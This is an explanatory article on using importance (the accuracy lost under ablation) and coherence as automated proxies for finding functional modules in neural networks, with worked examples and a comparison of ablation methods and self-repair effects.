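# Importance and coherence as automated proxies for functional modules in neural networks

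## What a functional module is and why its detection is automated

A functional module is a group of neurons in a neural network that carries out one sub-task a person can understand. In a network that recognises vehicles, a group that detects wheels would qualify. Normally, a researcher has to study a group by hand to decide whether it qualifies. In *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Casper and colleagues (2021) proposed two quantities that a computer can measure instead. Importance is how much performance the network loses without the group. Coherence is how consistently the group's neurons are associated with the same input feature or output class. The team compared both measures with those of random groups of neurons, because removing almost any neurons can reduce performance.

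### Neurons, layers and ablation

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "car", using many small units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by the weight of the connection it came along, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces any negative sum with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's outputs are mostly right. In ordinary training, nobody sets the weights by hand or assigns a neuron a job.

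In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest design, each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a map of activations, one for each position, called a channel. Hod and colleagues count each channel as one neuron, so a group of neurons in a convolutional network is a group of channels.

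A feature is a property of the input that an activation might track, such as an edge at a certain angle, a patch of fur, or a wheel. Researchers often treat neurons as feature detectors and take a high activation to mean that the feature is present. This working assumption fits some neurons much better than others.

The networks in these experiments are classifiers, which assign each image to one class from a fixed list. Their accuracy is the share of images they label correctly in a test set not used in training. A simple way to find out how much a group of neurons matters is to remove it and measure accuracy again. This is called ablation, or lesioning, a term from neuroscience. Hod and colleagues set every weight into or out of the group to zero and run the network on the test set again. If accuracy falls from 95% to 91%, the group contributed four percentage points.

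### Functional and structural modules

In *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) surveyed the literature and found no agreed definition of modularity. They list several properties that people expect of a module: it can be replaced, combined with others or reused, it interacts little with other modules, and it specialises in some function. Authors typically use only one or two of these properties.

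Hod and colleagues define modularity in terms of functional specialisation, which they later renamed local specialisation. In their definition, a network is modular to the extent that parts of it can be described as performing some comprehensible sub-task that bears on the overall task. This is a matter of degree, so a network may contain a few groups of neurons with clear sub-tasks and others that nobody can interpret. Because the sub-task must bear on the overall task, a group that accurately tracks image brightness would not count if the network's output never depends on brightness.

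Another common meaning of "module" concerns wiring. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, describe modules as groups of nodes with dense connections among themselves and sparse connections to other groups. That is a structural module, and a researcher can look for one in the weights alone, without running the network on a single image. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), for example, defines the isolation of a group C as

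$$I(C) = \frac{W_{\text{int}}}{W_{\text{int}} + W_{\text{ext}}}$$

where W_int is the sum of the absolute weights on connections between members of C, and W_ext is the sum on connections between a member and an outsider, in either direction. If the inside weights add up to 6 and the weights across the boundary add up to 2, the isolation is 0.75. A group with no outside connections scores 1.

A structural module need not have a function of its own. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks from two parallel modules with an adjustable number of connections between them. The networks had to report whether two digits had the same parity (both odd or both even). The modules could specialise by each handling one digit, but they did so only when the connections between them were extremely sparse. As Sun and Guyon recount,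 even a moderate number of interconnections left the modules functionally entangled. On this basis, Béna and Goodman warn people who study the wiring of real brains that even fairly strong structural modularity may have no bearing on function.

Conversely, a group of neurons can share a function without being isolated. Suppose eight neurons in one layer all respond to wheels, and each sends connections of similar strength to every neuron in the next layer. Together they do one comprehensible job. But neurons in the same layer of an ordinary feed-forward network have no connections to each other, so W_int is zero, and so is the isolation. The same holds for any group within a single layer, and those are the groups that Hod and colleagues test. They still use wiring in one of their ways of proposing groups, which runs spectral clustering on the network's weights and takes each resulting cluster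 one layer at a time. This procedure leaves open whether a group does anything in particular, which importance and coherence are meant to help determine.

Some researchers define modules without reference to wiring. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) defines a module as a cluster of units that function similarly. Units may be similar in what activates them or in how they affect later parts of the network. The study also checks whether different measures of similarity group the same units together.

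### Why the definition needs a person

"Comprehensible" is the hard word in the definition. No formula settles whether a sub-task is comprehensible; somebody has to comprehend it.

In a well-known example from the Circuits project, published in the online journal *Distill* in 2020, Cammarata and colleagues examined an image classifier by hand and found a neuron that detects cars. According to Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, the neuron takes a weighted combination of a window detector, a car-body detector and a wheel detector. To establish this, a researcher has to work out what each part detects, for instance by generating images that strongly excite a neuron and looking at them, and then read the weights that connect those parts to the car detector. This careful work explains a handful of neurons.

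Filan notes that the largest models have trillions of parameters and that a single neuron can have connections to more than 10,000 others. Even in the small convolutional networks from the 2021 experiments, which have 64 neurons in each convolutional layer, there are about 4.4 billion ways to pick eight neurons from one layer. A clustering algorithm greatly reduces the number of groups to consider, but many remain. A mid-sized network with 13 convolutional layers and 16 clusters can yield up to 208 groups. Hod and colleagues trained five such networks and clustered each in four ways, for up to 4,160 groups. A human judge would also need to review random groups for comparison, preferably without knowing which were which, since people can find a theme in almost any set of pictures.

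Filan wants to look for functional modules because of a concern about how networks behave outside their training conditions. Two networks can act identically on the training data and still pursue different goals in a richer environment, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Someone who understood the computation inside a network might be able to predict this. Filan leans towards thinking of a network as a computer program with many steps, in which case it makes sense to look for the subroutines, much as a programmer reads a large program one part at a time.

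In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) wrote that the inspection methods of the time failed to link modules to their functionality. Their own method uses masks that switch off part of a network's weights, which let them find, for example, the weights responsible for one particular class. A researcher using this method has to specify the function before searching for the weights behind it.

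Hod and colleagues start with a group of neurons rather than a sub-task, and look for signs that the group performs one. They derive two such signs, importance and coherence, from three conditions that an ideally modular network would meet. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, so the two quantities are proxies for human judgment and can disagree with it.

### How the proposal developed

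The idea grew out of work on wiring at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at UC Berkeley. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) studied multilayer perceptrons trained to classify small images, and defined modules by their structure. Training followed by pruning, which deletes weights, produced networks that were more modular than randomly initialised ones, and often significantly more modular than random networks with the same sparse distribution of weights. The effect was much stronger in networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training. The paper focused mainly on the network's graph, but it also included exploratory tests of how much different modules mattered for performance, an early form of importance, and of how they depended on one another.

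Later work complicates the claim in that title that networks are "surprisingly modular". Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, found pretrained models to be highly unclusterable, and they added a term to the training objective to push networks towards separate clusters. The two findings may be compatible. Filan and his co-authors mostly compared trained networks with random ones, or with copies with shuffled weights. A network can be more clusterable than its shuffled copies and still have many strong connections between its clusters. Anyone who hopes to study each cluster on its own needs those connections to be few or weak, and the comparison with shuffled copies gives little assurance of that.

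In 2021 the group shifted its focus from wiring to function. Its first paper on this, *Importance and Coherence*, introduced the two proxies, and *Detecting Modularity in Deep Neural Networks* followed in October of that year. The February 2022 revision is retitled *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* and uses "local specialization" instead of "modularity".

A narrower term than "module" seems better. In his 2024 thesis, which collects this research, Filan divides modularity into structural separation and functional specialisation. Importance and coherence concern specialisation. A group of neurons could score high on both and still be heavily connected to the rest of the network, so calling it a module would suggest a separation that nobody had measured.

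### Screening

Hod and colleagues present their tests as a way of screening a network. Interpretability researchers already used ablation, and images optimised to excite particular neurons, to explain what those neurons do. Hod and colleagues use the same kinds of data earlier, to decide whether a group of neurons is worth explaining at all. Screening is useful because the clustering algorithm does not reliably find functional modules. Filan reports that some, but not all, of the groups it finds are important and coherent.

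When a group of neurons scores well, a person still has to work out what it does. Suppose that ablating a certain group of 20 neurons lowers accuracy by six points, while ablating random groups of 20 from the same layer lowers it by one or two. That is a good reason to examine the group, but it doesn't show whether the neurons detect wheels, whiskers, or something we have no word for. Hod and colleagues say explicitly that their methods do not identify the sub-task a group performs or the relationships between groups. So the proxies could not have produced the account of the car detector, which is mostly about how the parts relate to the whole. At best they could have drawn attention to some of the neurons involved.

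The team also concedes that it cannot be sure the proxies reliably pick out groups a human would understand. If a group scores well but turns out to be hard to understand, a researcher loses some time. A real functional module that scores low is a bigger problem, because a researcher who trusts the proxies has no reason to examine it.

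## From an ideal modular network to the two proxies

Hod and colleagues imagined an ideal network in which every group of neurons has its own sub-task, and worked out what a computer could measure in it. They argued that if a group is a functional module, it should score high. How often a real functional module scores low depends on how far real networks are from this ideal. A researcher who screens an ordinary network has to reason in the opposite direction, from scores to modules, which is riskier.

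### Three conditions

The imagined network meets three conditions:

1. Each sub-task is necessary for good performance on the overall task.
2. Only one group of neurons carries out each sub-task.
3. Each group carries out only one sub-task.

For example, a network might sort photographs into cars, buses, cats and dogs, and label 95% of them correctly. In one layer, eight neurons detect wheels and eight others detect fur. The first condition means the network would make more mistakes if it could not detect wheels. The second rules out a spare group of wheel detectors, and the third rules out a wheel group that also detects whiskers. The last two conditions are separate because a network with a spare wheel group could still give every group a single job.

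Csordás and colleagues used weight masks to look for two similar properties. They say a network specialises if it uses different modules for very different functions, which is close to giving each group one job. It reuses modules if it applies the same one whenever it performs the same function, which is close to having no spares. They found that typical networks tend to specialise but not to reuse modules. They didn't need a necessity condition because they chose the functions themselves and knew that the task required them. Hod and colleagues do not choose the function, so they have to find out whether the network needs it.

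### Why an ideal module is important

Suppose the toy network needs to detect wheels and only one group of neurons does so. Ablating that group removes wheel detection, so the network mislabels some of the cars and its accuracy falls, which makes the group important. This argument assumes that wheel detection is necessary and that no other group can do it, but not that each group has only one job.

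The argument also requires that enough of the test photographs depend on the sub-task. If only one in 500 does, ablating the whole group lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. The ablation must also remove the sub-task without disturbing the rest of the network, which not every ablation method does.

The argument also gives no reason to expect a bigger fall than removing a random group would cause. Eight random neurons might include two wheel detectors, two fur detectors and four others. Losing a quarter of the neurons for several sub-tasks could do more harm than losing all the neurons for one, or much less, depending on how much damage each sub-task can tolerate.

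### Why an ideal module is coherent

Eight neurons could do one job by each performing a different step, so we can't infer how a group's individual neurons behave just from the group having one job. Hod and colleagues connect one job to coherence by adding the premise that neurons are feature detectors. If they are, the neurons in a group should tend to respond strongly to inputs containing features relevant to the group's sub-task. For example, all eight neurons in the wheel group should respond to photographs containing wheels. A neuron whose activation drops whenever a wheel appears carries the same information, so Hod and colleagues describe two strongly anticorrelated neurons as highly coherent.

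The feature-detector premise is open to doubt, partly because of work by Filan, one of the people who proposed the proxies. He trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player earns 10 for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. The networks had low test error, but when he generated images that strongly excited the final neuron, which outputs the reward prediction, the images showed no sensible representation of whether the player had reached the coin. He also trained a linear probe, a simple model that reads a feature off the network's activations, and could not recover the distance between player and coin with high accuracy. The result may not carry over to image classifiers, since these networks predict rewards, but it shows that a network can do well on test data without any sign of a feature that a person would consider essential.

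The argument also has a smaller gap. Its conclusion is that neurons respond to features relevant to the sub-task, whereas coherence requires them to be associated with the *same* feature. This difference matters when a sub-task combines several features, but not for the wheel group, whose sub-task is to detect one feature.

### When a condition fails

If a sub-task is unnecessary, the group that performs it has little or no importance, but its coherence is unaffected. For example, a group might track brightness in a network whose output doesn't depend on brightness. Low importance is the right result there, since the group is not a functional module. Low importance is less clearly right when the network needs the sub-task only for a few unusual photographs, because a person might call that sub-task relevant even though removing the group would cause only a tiny loss of accuracy.

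A duplicate lowers a module's importance only if it can replace the module on the same input. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each. The networks learned two adders in largely separate weights, although one could have served both sums. In a feed-forward network, removing the weights needed for the first sum cut accuracy on it from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second fell only to 94%. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input over several steps, accuracy after removal was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. Both adders were important because neither received the other's numbers, so neither could replace the other. If two groups of neurons instead detected wheels in the same photographs, either could replace the other, and each would have low importance. Duplication would not change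 coherence in either case.

A group with two jobs is usually more important than a group with one, because removing it takes away two sub-tasks. It is also less coherent, unless both jobs involve the same feature. How often groups have two jobs may vary with depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to either add or multiply the same pair of numbers, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers.

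Even a group that meets all three conditions can have low coherence if its neurons are not feature detectors. Csordás and colleagues suggest that one can view neurons as "wires", with the weights doing the computation. On that view, what excites a neuron may reveal little about its function. Importance does not depend on neurons being feature detectors, since a researcher can measure the loss of accuracy without knowing what excites them.

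### From a high score back to a module

An ideal module is important and coherent, but other groups can be too, because something else may have produced their scores. A microprocessor is a good test of how far ablation can mislead, because chip designers know exactly what each part does.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, so an experimenter might conclude that they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple functions, such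 as adding binary digits, and one game happens to depend on a particular transistor when the others do not. A transistor can therefore be important to one game without performing a sub-task specific to that game.

Jonas and Kording removed single transistors, and groups of transistors may be easier to interpret. They accept that removing a larger piece of circuitry, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, though they would not call the result understanding.

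*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable, describes a case in which the inference works. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and picks out the few with a specific fault in the video output. The damage in these machines overlaps at the video card, so she concludes, correctly, that the display needs the video card. Choosing machines with a specific fault helps because a smashed power supply would also blank the display, but it would disable everything else too. Importance, measured as a fall in overall accuracy, does not distinguish the video card from the power supply.

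### Hard cases

Neural networks can contain groups much like that power supply. Suppose a layer divides every activation by the layer's total activation, and four of its neurons each have an activation of 20 on every photograph. If all the other neurons together add another 20, the divisor is 100, and a wheel signal of 10 becomes 0.1. Removing the four neurons lowers the divisor to 20, so the same signal becomes 0.5. A later neuron with a threshold of 0.08 then responds to wheel signals above 1.6 instead of 8, so it may detect wheels where there are none, and accuracy could collapse. The four neurons are therefore very important, but their activation does not correlate with any feature because it is the same for every photograph. Setting the scale is arguably a comprehensible sub-task, but coherence cannot reveal it.

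A duplicated module, by contrast, can be coherent but unimportant. Suppose the toy network has two wheel groups, and a neuron in the next layer adds up their signals and responds to any total above 1. Each group contributes 3 when the photograph contains a wheel. Ablating one group lowers the total from 6 to 3, so the later neuron still responds and accuracy stays at 95%. Ablating both lowers accuracy to, say, 80%. Both groups are coherent and have a clear sub-task, but a researcher who ablates one at a time will find neither important. If the clustering algorithm puts all 16 neurons into one candidate group, that group will be important. Each original group would also be important if the later neuron needed a total above 4.

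Copies inside a single group cause a different problem. Eight neurons that all detect the same vertical edge are coherent, and if no other neurons detect it, removing all eight may well harm the network's performance. Hod and colleagues expect their clustering methods to group such neurons. They describe the resulting groups as coherent and perhaps important, but arguably less interesting than a group with a compound sub-task. Detecting a vertical edge might qualify as a sub-task under the definition, but eight copies detect nothing that one neuron does not, and groups were studied to find functions that single neurons do not show.

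Hod and colleagues cite the car detector that Cammarata and colleagues found by hand as evidence that ordinary networks develop modules, but whether it counts as coherent depends on how one measures coherence. In a simplified version, three window detectors, three car-body detectors and two wheel detectors in one layer all feed a single car neuron. Together the eight detectors do something a person can understand, and the network recognises cars much less well without them. But a house excites only the window detectors and a bicycle only the wheel detectors, so over many photographs the three kinds of detector often respond separately. A test that searches for one image to excite the whole group might still succeed, since a picture of a car contains all three parts.

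High scores also do not show where a module ends. If the eight wheel detectors of the original toy network are split into two groups of four, each half is as coherent as the whole. If wheel detection needs most of the eight neurons, removing either half might lower performance by 4 percentage points, and removing all eight might lower it by 5, so both halves look like modules. Ablating them together would help to expose the mistake, because the separate drops add up to 8 points, more than the joint drop of 5. This happens because neither half is much use without the other. For the two interchangeable wheel groups, by contrast, the separate drops add up to zero, and the joint drop is 15 points.

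| Importance | Coherence | A functional module with these scores | Another group with these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The only wheel group | Eight copies of one edge detector; half of the wheel group |
| High | Low | A group that detects different parts of a car, on some measures | A group that sets the scale of all activations |
| Low | High | One of two interchangeable wheel groups | A group that tracks brightness in a network that ignores it |
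| Low | Low | One of two interchangeable groups that detect different parts of a car | Neurons that respond to unrelated features and make no difference to the output |

### How much a score is worth

Since every combination of scores can come from a module or from something else, the scores cannot prove anything about a particular group. They can still be evidence. By Bayes' rule, a high score changes the odds that a group is a module as follows:

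$$\frac{P(\text{module} \mid \text{high})}{P(\text{not module} \mid \text{high})} = \frac{P(\text{module})}{P(\text{not module})} \times \frac{P(\text{high} \mid \text{module})}{P(\text{high} \mid \text{not module})}$$

Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate groups are modules, and that 8 of those 10 score high. If 18 of the other 90 also score high, then 8 of the 26 high-scoring groups are modules, or 31%. The score is then a useful screen, because a researcher can find most of the modules by examining about a quarter of the groups. But if 36 of the other 90 score high, only 18% of the high-scoring groups are modules, which is not much better than picking groups at random.

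The argument from the three conditions bears only on how many modules score high, but the value of the screen depends heavily on how many other groups also score high. Comparison with random groups of the same size from the same layer helps, because it shows how often arbitrary neurons would score as high. But a clustering algorithm tends to pick neurons with similar weights or activations, and therefore near-copies, which can score high without forming an interesting module. Hod and colleagues offer some evidence that redundancy does not fully explain their results, but their evidence doesn't show what share of the high-scoring groups consists of copies.

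Requiring a group to be both important and coherent rules out some groups that are not modules. The group that sets the scale fails on coherence, and the unused brightness group fails on importance. But the edge-detector copies and the half-module pass both tests, so two high scores are weaker evidence of a module than they would be if the two proxies' errors were independent.

The two scores can also come from different sets of neurons within one group. If eight neurons all respond to wheels but only two of them affect the output, the group's coherence comes from all eight and its importance from those two. *Clustering units in neural networks* suggests this may happen, since it found little agreement in simple fully connected networks between clusters based on how neurons respond to inputs and clusters based on how they affect outputs.

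Hod and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies may not track modularity that humans can understand, and Filan repeats the caveat nearly verbatim in his thesis. They do argue that importance and coherence together are enough to imply some degree of "abstractability", which seems to mean that one can summarise what a group contributes without describing each neuron. This is plausible for a group that scores high on both, and the edge-detector copies, for instance, are abstractable in this sense. But abstractability is a weaker property than performing an interesting sub-task, and importance alone would not establish it, since removing random neurons can also reduce accuracy.

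Low scores are even less reliable. In the first example above, only 2 of the 74 low-scoring groups are modules, so a researcher who skipped them all would miss little. But this assumes that 8 of the 10 modules score high. In a network with many interchangeable groups, perhaps only 3 would. Then 7 of the 79 low-scoring groups would be modules, or about 9%, compared with 10% of all groups.

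## Importance: the performance lost when a group is removed

How many real modules score low depends partly on how a researcher removes a group and what counts as damage. Hod and colleagues define the importance of a group of neurons c as

$$\text{Importance}(c) = \text{Acc}(\theta, \text{test}) - \text{Acc}(\mathcal{M}(\theta, c), \text{test})$$

where θ stands for all the network's weights, M(θ, c) is the same set of weights with every weight into or out of the group set to zero, and Acc is accuracy on the test images. The other weights stay as they were, so the network has no chance to learn its way around the loss. Some of the candidate groups come from clustering the neurons' activations, and the team kept the test images out of that step.

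Researchers had mostly used such lesions on single neurons. Hod and colleagues cite *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou et al., 2018) as an earlier example and apply the idea to groups of neurons.

### A worked example

Suppose a tiny network classifies photographs as cars or cats. Its last hidden layer has four neurons. A and B respond to wheels, C to windscreens and D to fur. The car score is A + B + C, the cat score is 2D, and the network outputs the label with the higher score. The test set has 1,000 photographs of four kinds.

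| Photographs | Number | Activations of A, B, C, D | Car and cat scores, intact | Car and cat scores without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars from the side | 300 | 1.5, 1.5, 0, 0.5 | 3 and 1: "car" | 0 and 1: "cat" |
| Cars from the front | 150 | 0.5, 0.5, 2, 0.5 | 3 and 1: "car" | 2 and 1: "car" |
| Cats | 500 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 0 and 4: "cat" | 0 and 4: "cat" |
| Cats beside bicycles | 50 | 2, 2, 0, 1.5 | 4 and 3: "car" | 0 and 3: "cat" |

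The intact network mislabels only the 50 cats beside bicycles, so its accuracy is 95%. Without A and B, it labels those cats correctly but mislabels the 300 cars seen from the side, so its accuracy is 70%. The importance of the wheel group is therefore 25 percentage points.

That is a net figure, because the network loses 30 points and gains 5. A group that caused as many mistakes as it prevented would have zero importance, and one that caused more would have negative importance. Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes too small to alter a label. For example, the car score for cars seen from the front drops from 3 to 2 without changing the label.

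Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead measure how far the ablated model's predictions move from those of the intact model, whether or not the intact model was right. On their measure, the 50 corrected cats would also count as damage. This makes sense for explaining everything a network does, including its mistakes, while accuracy makes sense for finding what the network needs to perform its task.

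### What replaces the group

Setting the weights out of A and B to zero has the same effect on the next layer as setting their activations to zero, which researchers call zero ablation. A and B also produce zero when a photograph contains no wheels. The ablated network therefore receives the signal for "no wheels" on every photograph, including those of cars, rather than simply lacking information about wheels.

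Mean ablation replaces each activation with the neuron's average over the data, which is 0.625 for both A and B, so together they add 1.25 to every car score. Cars seen from the side score 1.25 for "car" and 1 for "cat", so the network labels them correctly. It also labels the other three kinds correctly, and accuracy rises to 100%. The group's importance is therefore −5 points under mean ablation, compared with 25 points under zero ablation.

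Neither replacement depends on the photograph, so both remove the same information. The 30-point difference comes entirely from the choice of replacement. This network can tell cars from cats by fur alone, as long as the wheel neurons supply a suitable constant.

Li and Janson call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that later parts of the network use. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, and it can happen in two ways. The replacement may make one input look like another, as when a car appears to have no wheels. Or it may conflict with the other activations, creating a combination that never occurred in training. Training didn't prepare the later neurons for that combination, so their outputs may make no sense, and performance can collapse even if the group's own sub-task hardly mattered.

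The common methods differ in how they trade off these problems:

| Method | Replacement for the group's activation | What a fall in performance shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The network does worse when the group is silent |
| Mean ablation | Its average over the data | The network uses the way the group varies around its average |
| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, picked at random | The network does worse when the group carries a signal from an unrelated input |
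| Counterfactual ablation | Its value on a partner input that differs in one chosen respect | The group carries information about that difference |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does the least damage | The network needs information from the group, whatever constant replaces it |

The previous section described a group of neurons that sets the scale of all activations. These neurons have an activation of 20 on every photograph, so mean ablation would replace 20 with 20, and the group's measured importance would be zero. With zero ablation, the group is very important. Mean ablation suits a researcher who wants to know whether the group carries information about the photograph, and zero ablation suits one who wants to know whether the network could run without the group.

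Counterfactual ablation keeps the activations closer to ones the network normally produces, but someone has to construct the partner inputs. For a wheel group, these might be the same photographs with the wheels painted out. Constructing them requires a guess about what the group does, and Hod and colleagues want to test groups without guessing. A partner input also usually shares most of its content with the original, so the replacement activations may still contain useful information.

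Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, doesn't require such a guess. They use gradient descent, starting from the mean, to search for the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can beat the best one. Resampling mixes many values, and the average damage over a mixture can't be lower than the damage from the best value. Any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must therefore be spoofing.

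Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone. The model has to supply "John". They ablated its attention heads, which move information between words, and its multilayer perceptron blocks, which process each position separately. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So for a typical component, almost nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation was spoofing.

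Zero ablation also changed which components looked important. Its ranking of components correlated at 0.590 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier methods where suitable partner inputs exist, but they acknowledge that it isn't a perfect standard.

### The three methods on a larger model

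Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared counterfactual, mean and zero ablation on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with about 32 billion parameters. They gave it tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they picked out the 0.1% of neurons that seemed to contribute most, then ablated those neurons while the model worked on a *different* task from the same domain. The average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

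| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Counterfactual ablation did roughly three to eight times as much damage as mean ablation. Han and colleagues expected this because their partner inputs have a different correct answer. If the model is working out 132 − 129, for example, the selected neurons receive the activations they would have on 130 − 129, a deliberate form of spoofing that pushes the model towards 1 instead of 3. Han and colleagues also chose the neurons with a formula that estimates the effect of this kind of replacement, which probably widened the gap.

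They preferred counterfactual ablation partly because zeros can lie outside the range of natural activations. Yet zero ablation here did more damage than mean ablation in two domains and less in the other two, and the difference never exceeded 2.3 points. Li and Janson found a much larger gap, but they removed whole heads and blocks instead of a small number of scattered neurons, and their loss measure detects shifts too small to change an answer.

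The choice of method still affects some conclusions. Under zero ablation, the language neurons look more important to their own domain than the formal-reasoning neurons do to theirs, but under the other two methods the reverse is true. All three methods did support the study's main finding that ablating a domain's neurons did more damage within that domain than outside it.

Hod and colleagues use zeros throughout, and it's hard to say how badly spoofing distorts their importance scores. Their classifiers use ReLUs, so a single silent neuron is common, but a whole group of silent neurons might be unusual, especially for a photograph that would normally excite most of them. The comparison with random groups removes part of the problem, because the random groups are also set to zero. But it doesn't help if the clustering algorithm tends to group neurons with high average activations. Silencing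 those would disturb the network more than silencing random neurons, which would make the group look important. Repeating the test with mean ablation would be an easy way to check this.

### Relevance and replaceability

Spoofing can make a group look more important than it is. Redundancy has the opposite effect, as with the two interchangeable wheel groups.

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, measured relevance to the task and replaceability by other neurons separately, for single channels in image classifiers. They start with the margin T, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The task relevance of channel i depends on the correlation ρ between T and the channel's average activation on an image:

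$$I(T; Y_i) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 - \rho_{T,i}^2\right)$$

A correlation of zero gives a relevance of zero, a correlation of 0.6 gives 0.22, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83. The channel's overlap with its peers applies the same formula to its correlation with each of the other channels in the layer, and takes the average:

$$\bar{R}_X(i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 - \rho_{ij}^2\right)$$

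where N is the number of channels in the layer. An average can hide a close substitute. If a channel in a layer of 64 has a correlation of 0.9 with one peer and none with the other 62, its overlap is only 0.013, although that one peer could supply most of its signal. Safaai and colleagues therefore also tested how well a channel's eight best peers could jointly reconstruct it.

They trained three kinds of network (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2) five times each on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A channel's relevance was nearly unrelated to its overlap with its peers. The correlation between overlap and a quantity that almost coincides with relevance was about 0.05. Relevance was also nearly unrelated to how strongly a channel responds to variation in its input, with an average correlation of 0.012 within layers. The networks seem to learn this second separation,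 since the correlation was about 0.7 in both ResNet-18 and VGG-16 before training.

Next, they ablated 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and recorded how much the loss rose. When the damage was more than trivial, they substituted a reconstruction of the missing channel from its eight best peers. This helped in 84.3% of cases and repaired a median of 68.7% of the damage. Among channels of similar relevance, the quality of the reconstruction correlated at 0.218 with how much damage the substitution repaired. Relevance itself had a correlation of −0.004.

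The experiment shows that the peers usually contain much of what the missing channel carried, but the experimenters extracted this information and passed it on themselves. An ablated network does this only if its existing weights already draw on the peers in the right way. That may be why peer support only weakly predicted the damage from plain ablation. Adding it to a score based on input response raised the agreement with low damage only from 0.125 to 0.171. So a channel can be replaceable in principle and still be important by the formula of Hod and colleagues.

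The contrast was clearer when Safaai and colleagues removed many channels at once to shrink the networks. They ranked channels by different scores and compared the resulting networks' accuracy at equal amounts of computation. On a summary of accuracy over a range of sizes, the best score based on input response and peer overlap beat the best score based on task relevance by 8.0 percentage points on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2. Relevance is evidently a poor guide to which channels a network can lose. But on VGG-16, removing the channels with the smallest weights beat the best overlap-based score by 9.7 points.

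When a group has low importance, measuring its overlap with the rest of the layer would help a researcher tell whether the group is redundant or unused, and would take little extra work.

### Compensation by later layers

Safaai and colleagues looked mainly for substitutes within the same layer. Later layers can also compensate for a removed group, and most of the evidence on this comes from language models.

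In these models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore separate a component's direct effect, which is what it adds to the logit of the right word, from the total effect of removing it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removal might also disrupt later layers.

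In a study of a model with 7 billion parameters, researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than before. Some late multilayer perceptron layers, which normally reduce the logit of the leading word, reduced it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, which had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn such backups.

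McGrath and colleagues warn that a small ablation effect does not show that a component is unimportant. They add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, compensation would not only add noise to a screen but also tend to hide the groups a researcher most wants to find.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later found this effect in models of several families and sizes. They ablated single attention heads on ordinary text and defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from word to word, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

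Perhaps 30% of this compensation came from rescaling, which involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the total smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks by a factor of 1.02. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Zero ablation can shrink the divisor so much that the right word's logit rises, even though the head had been raising it.

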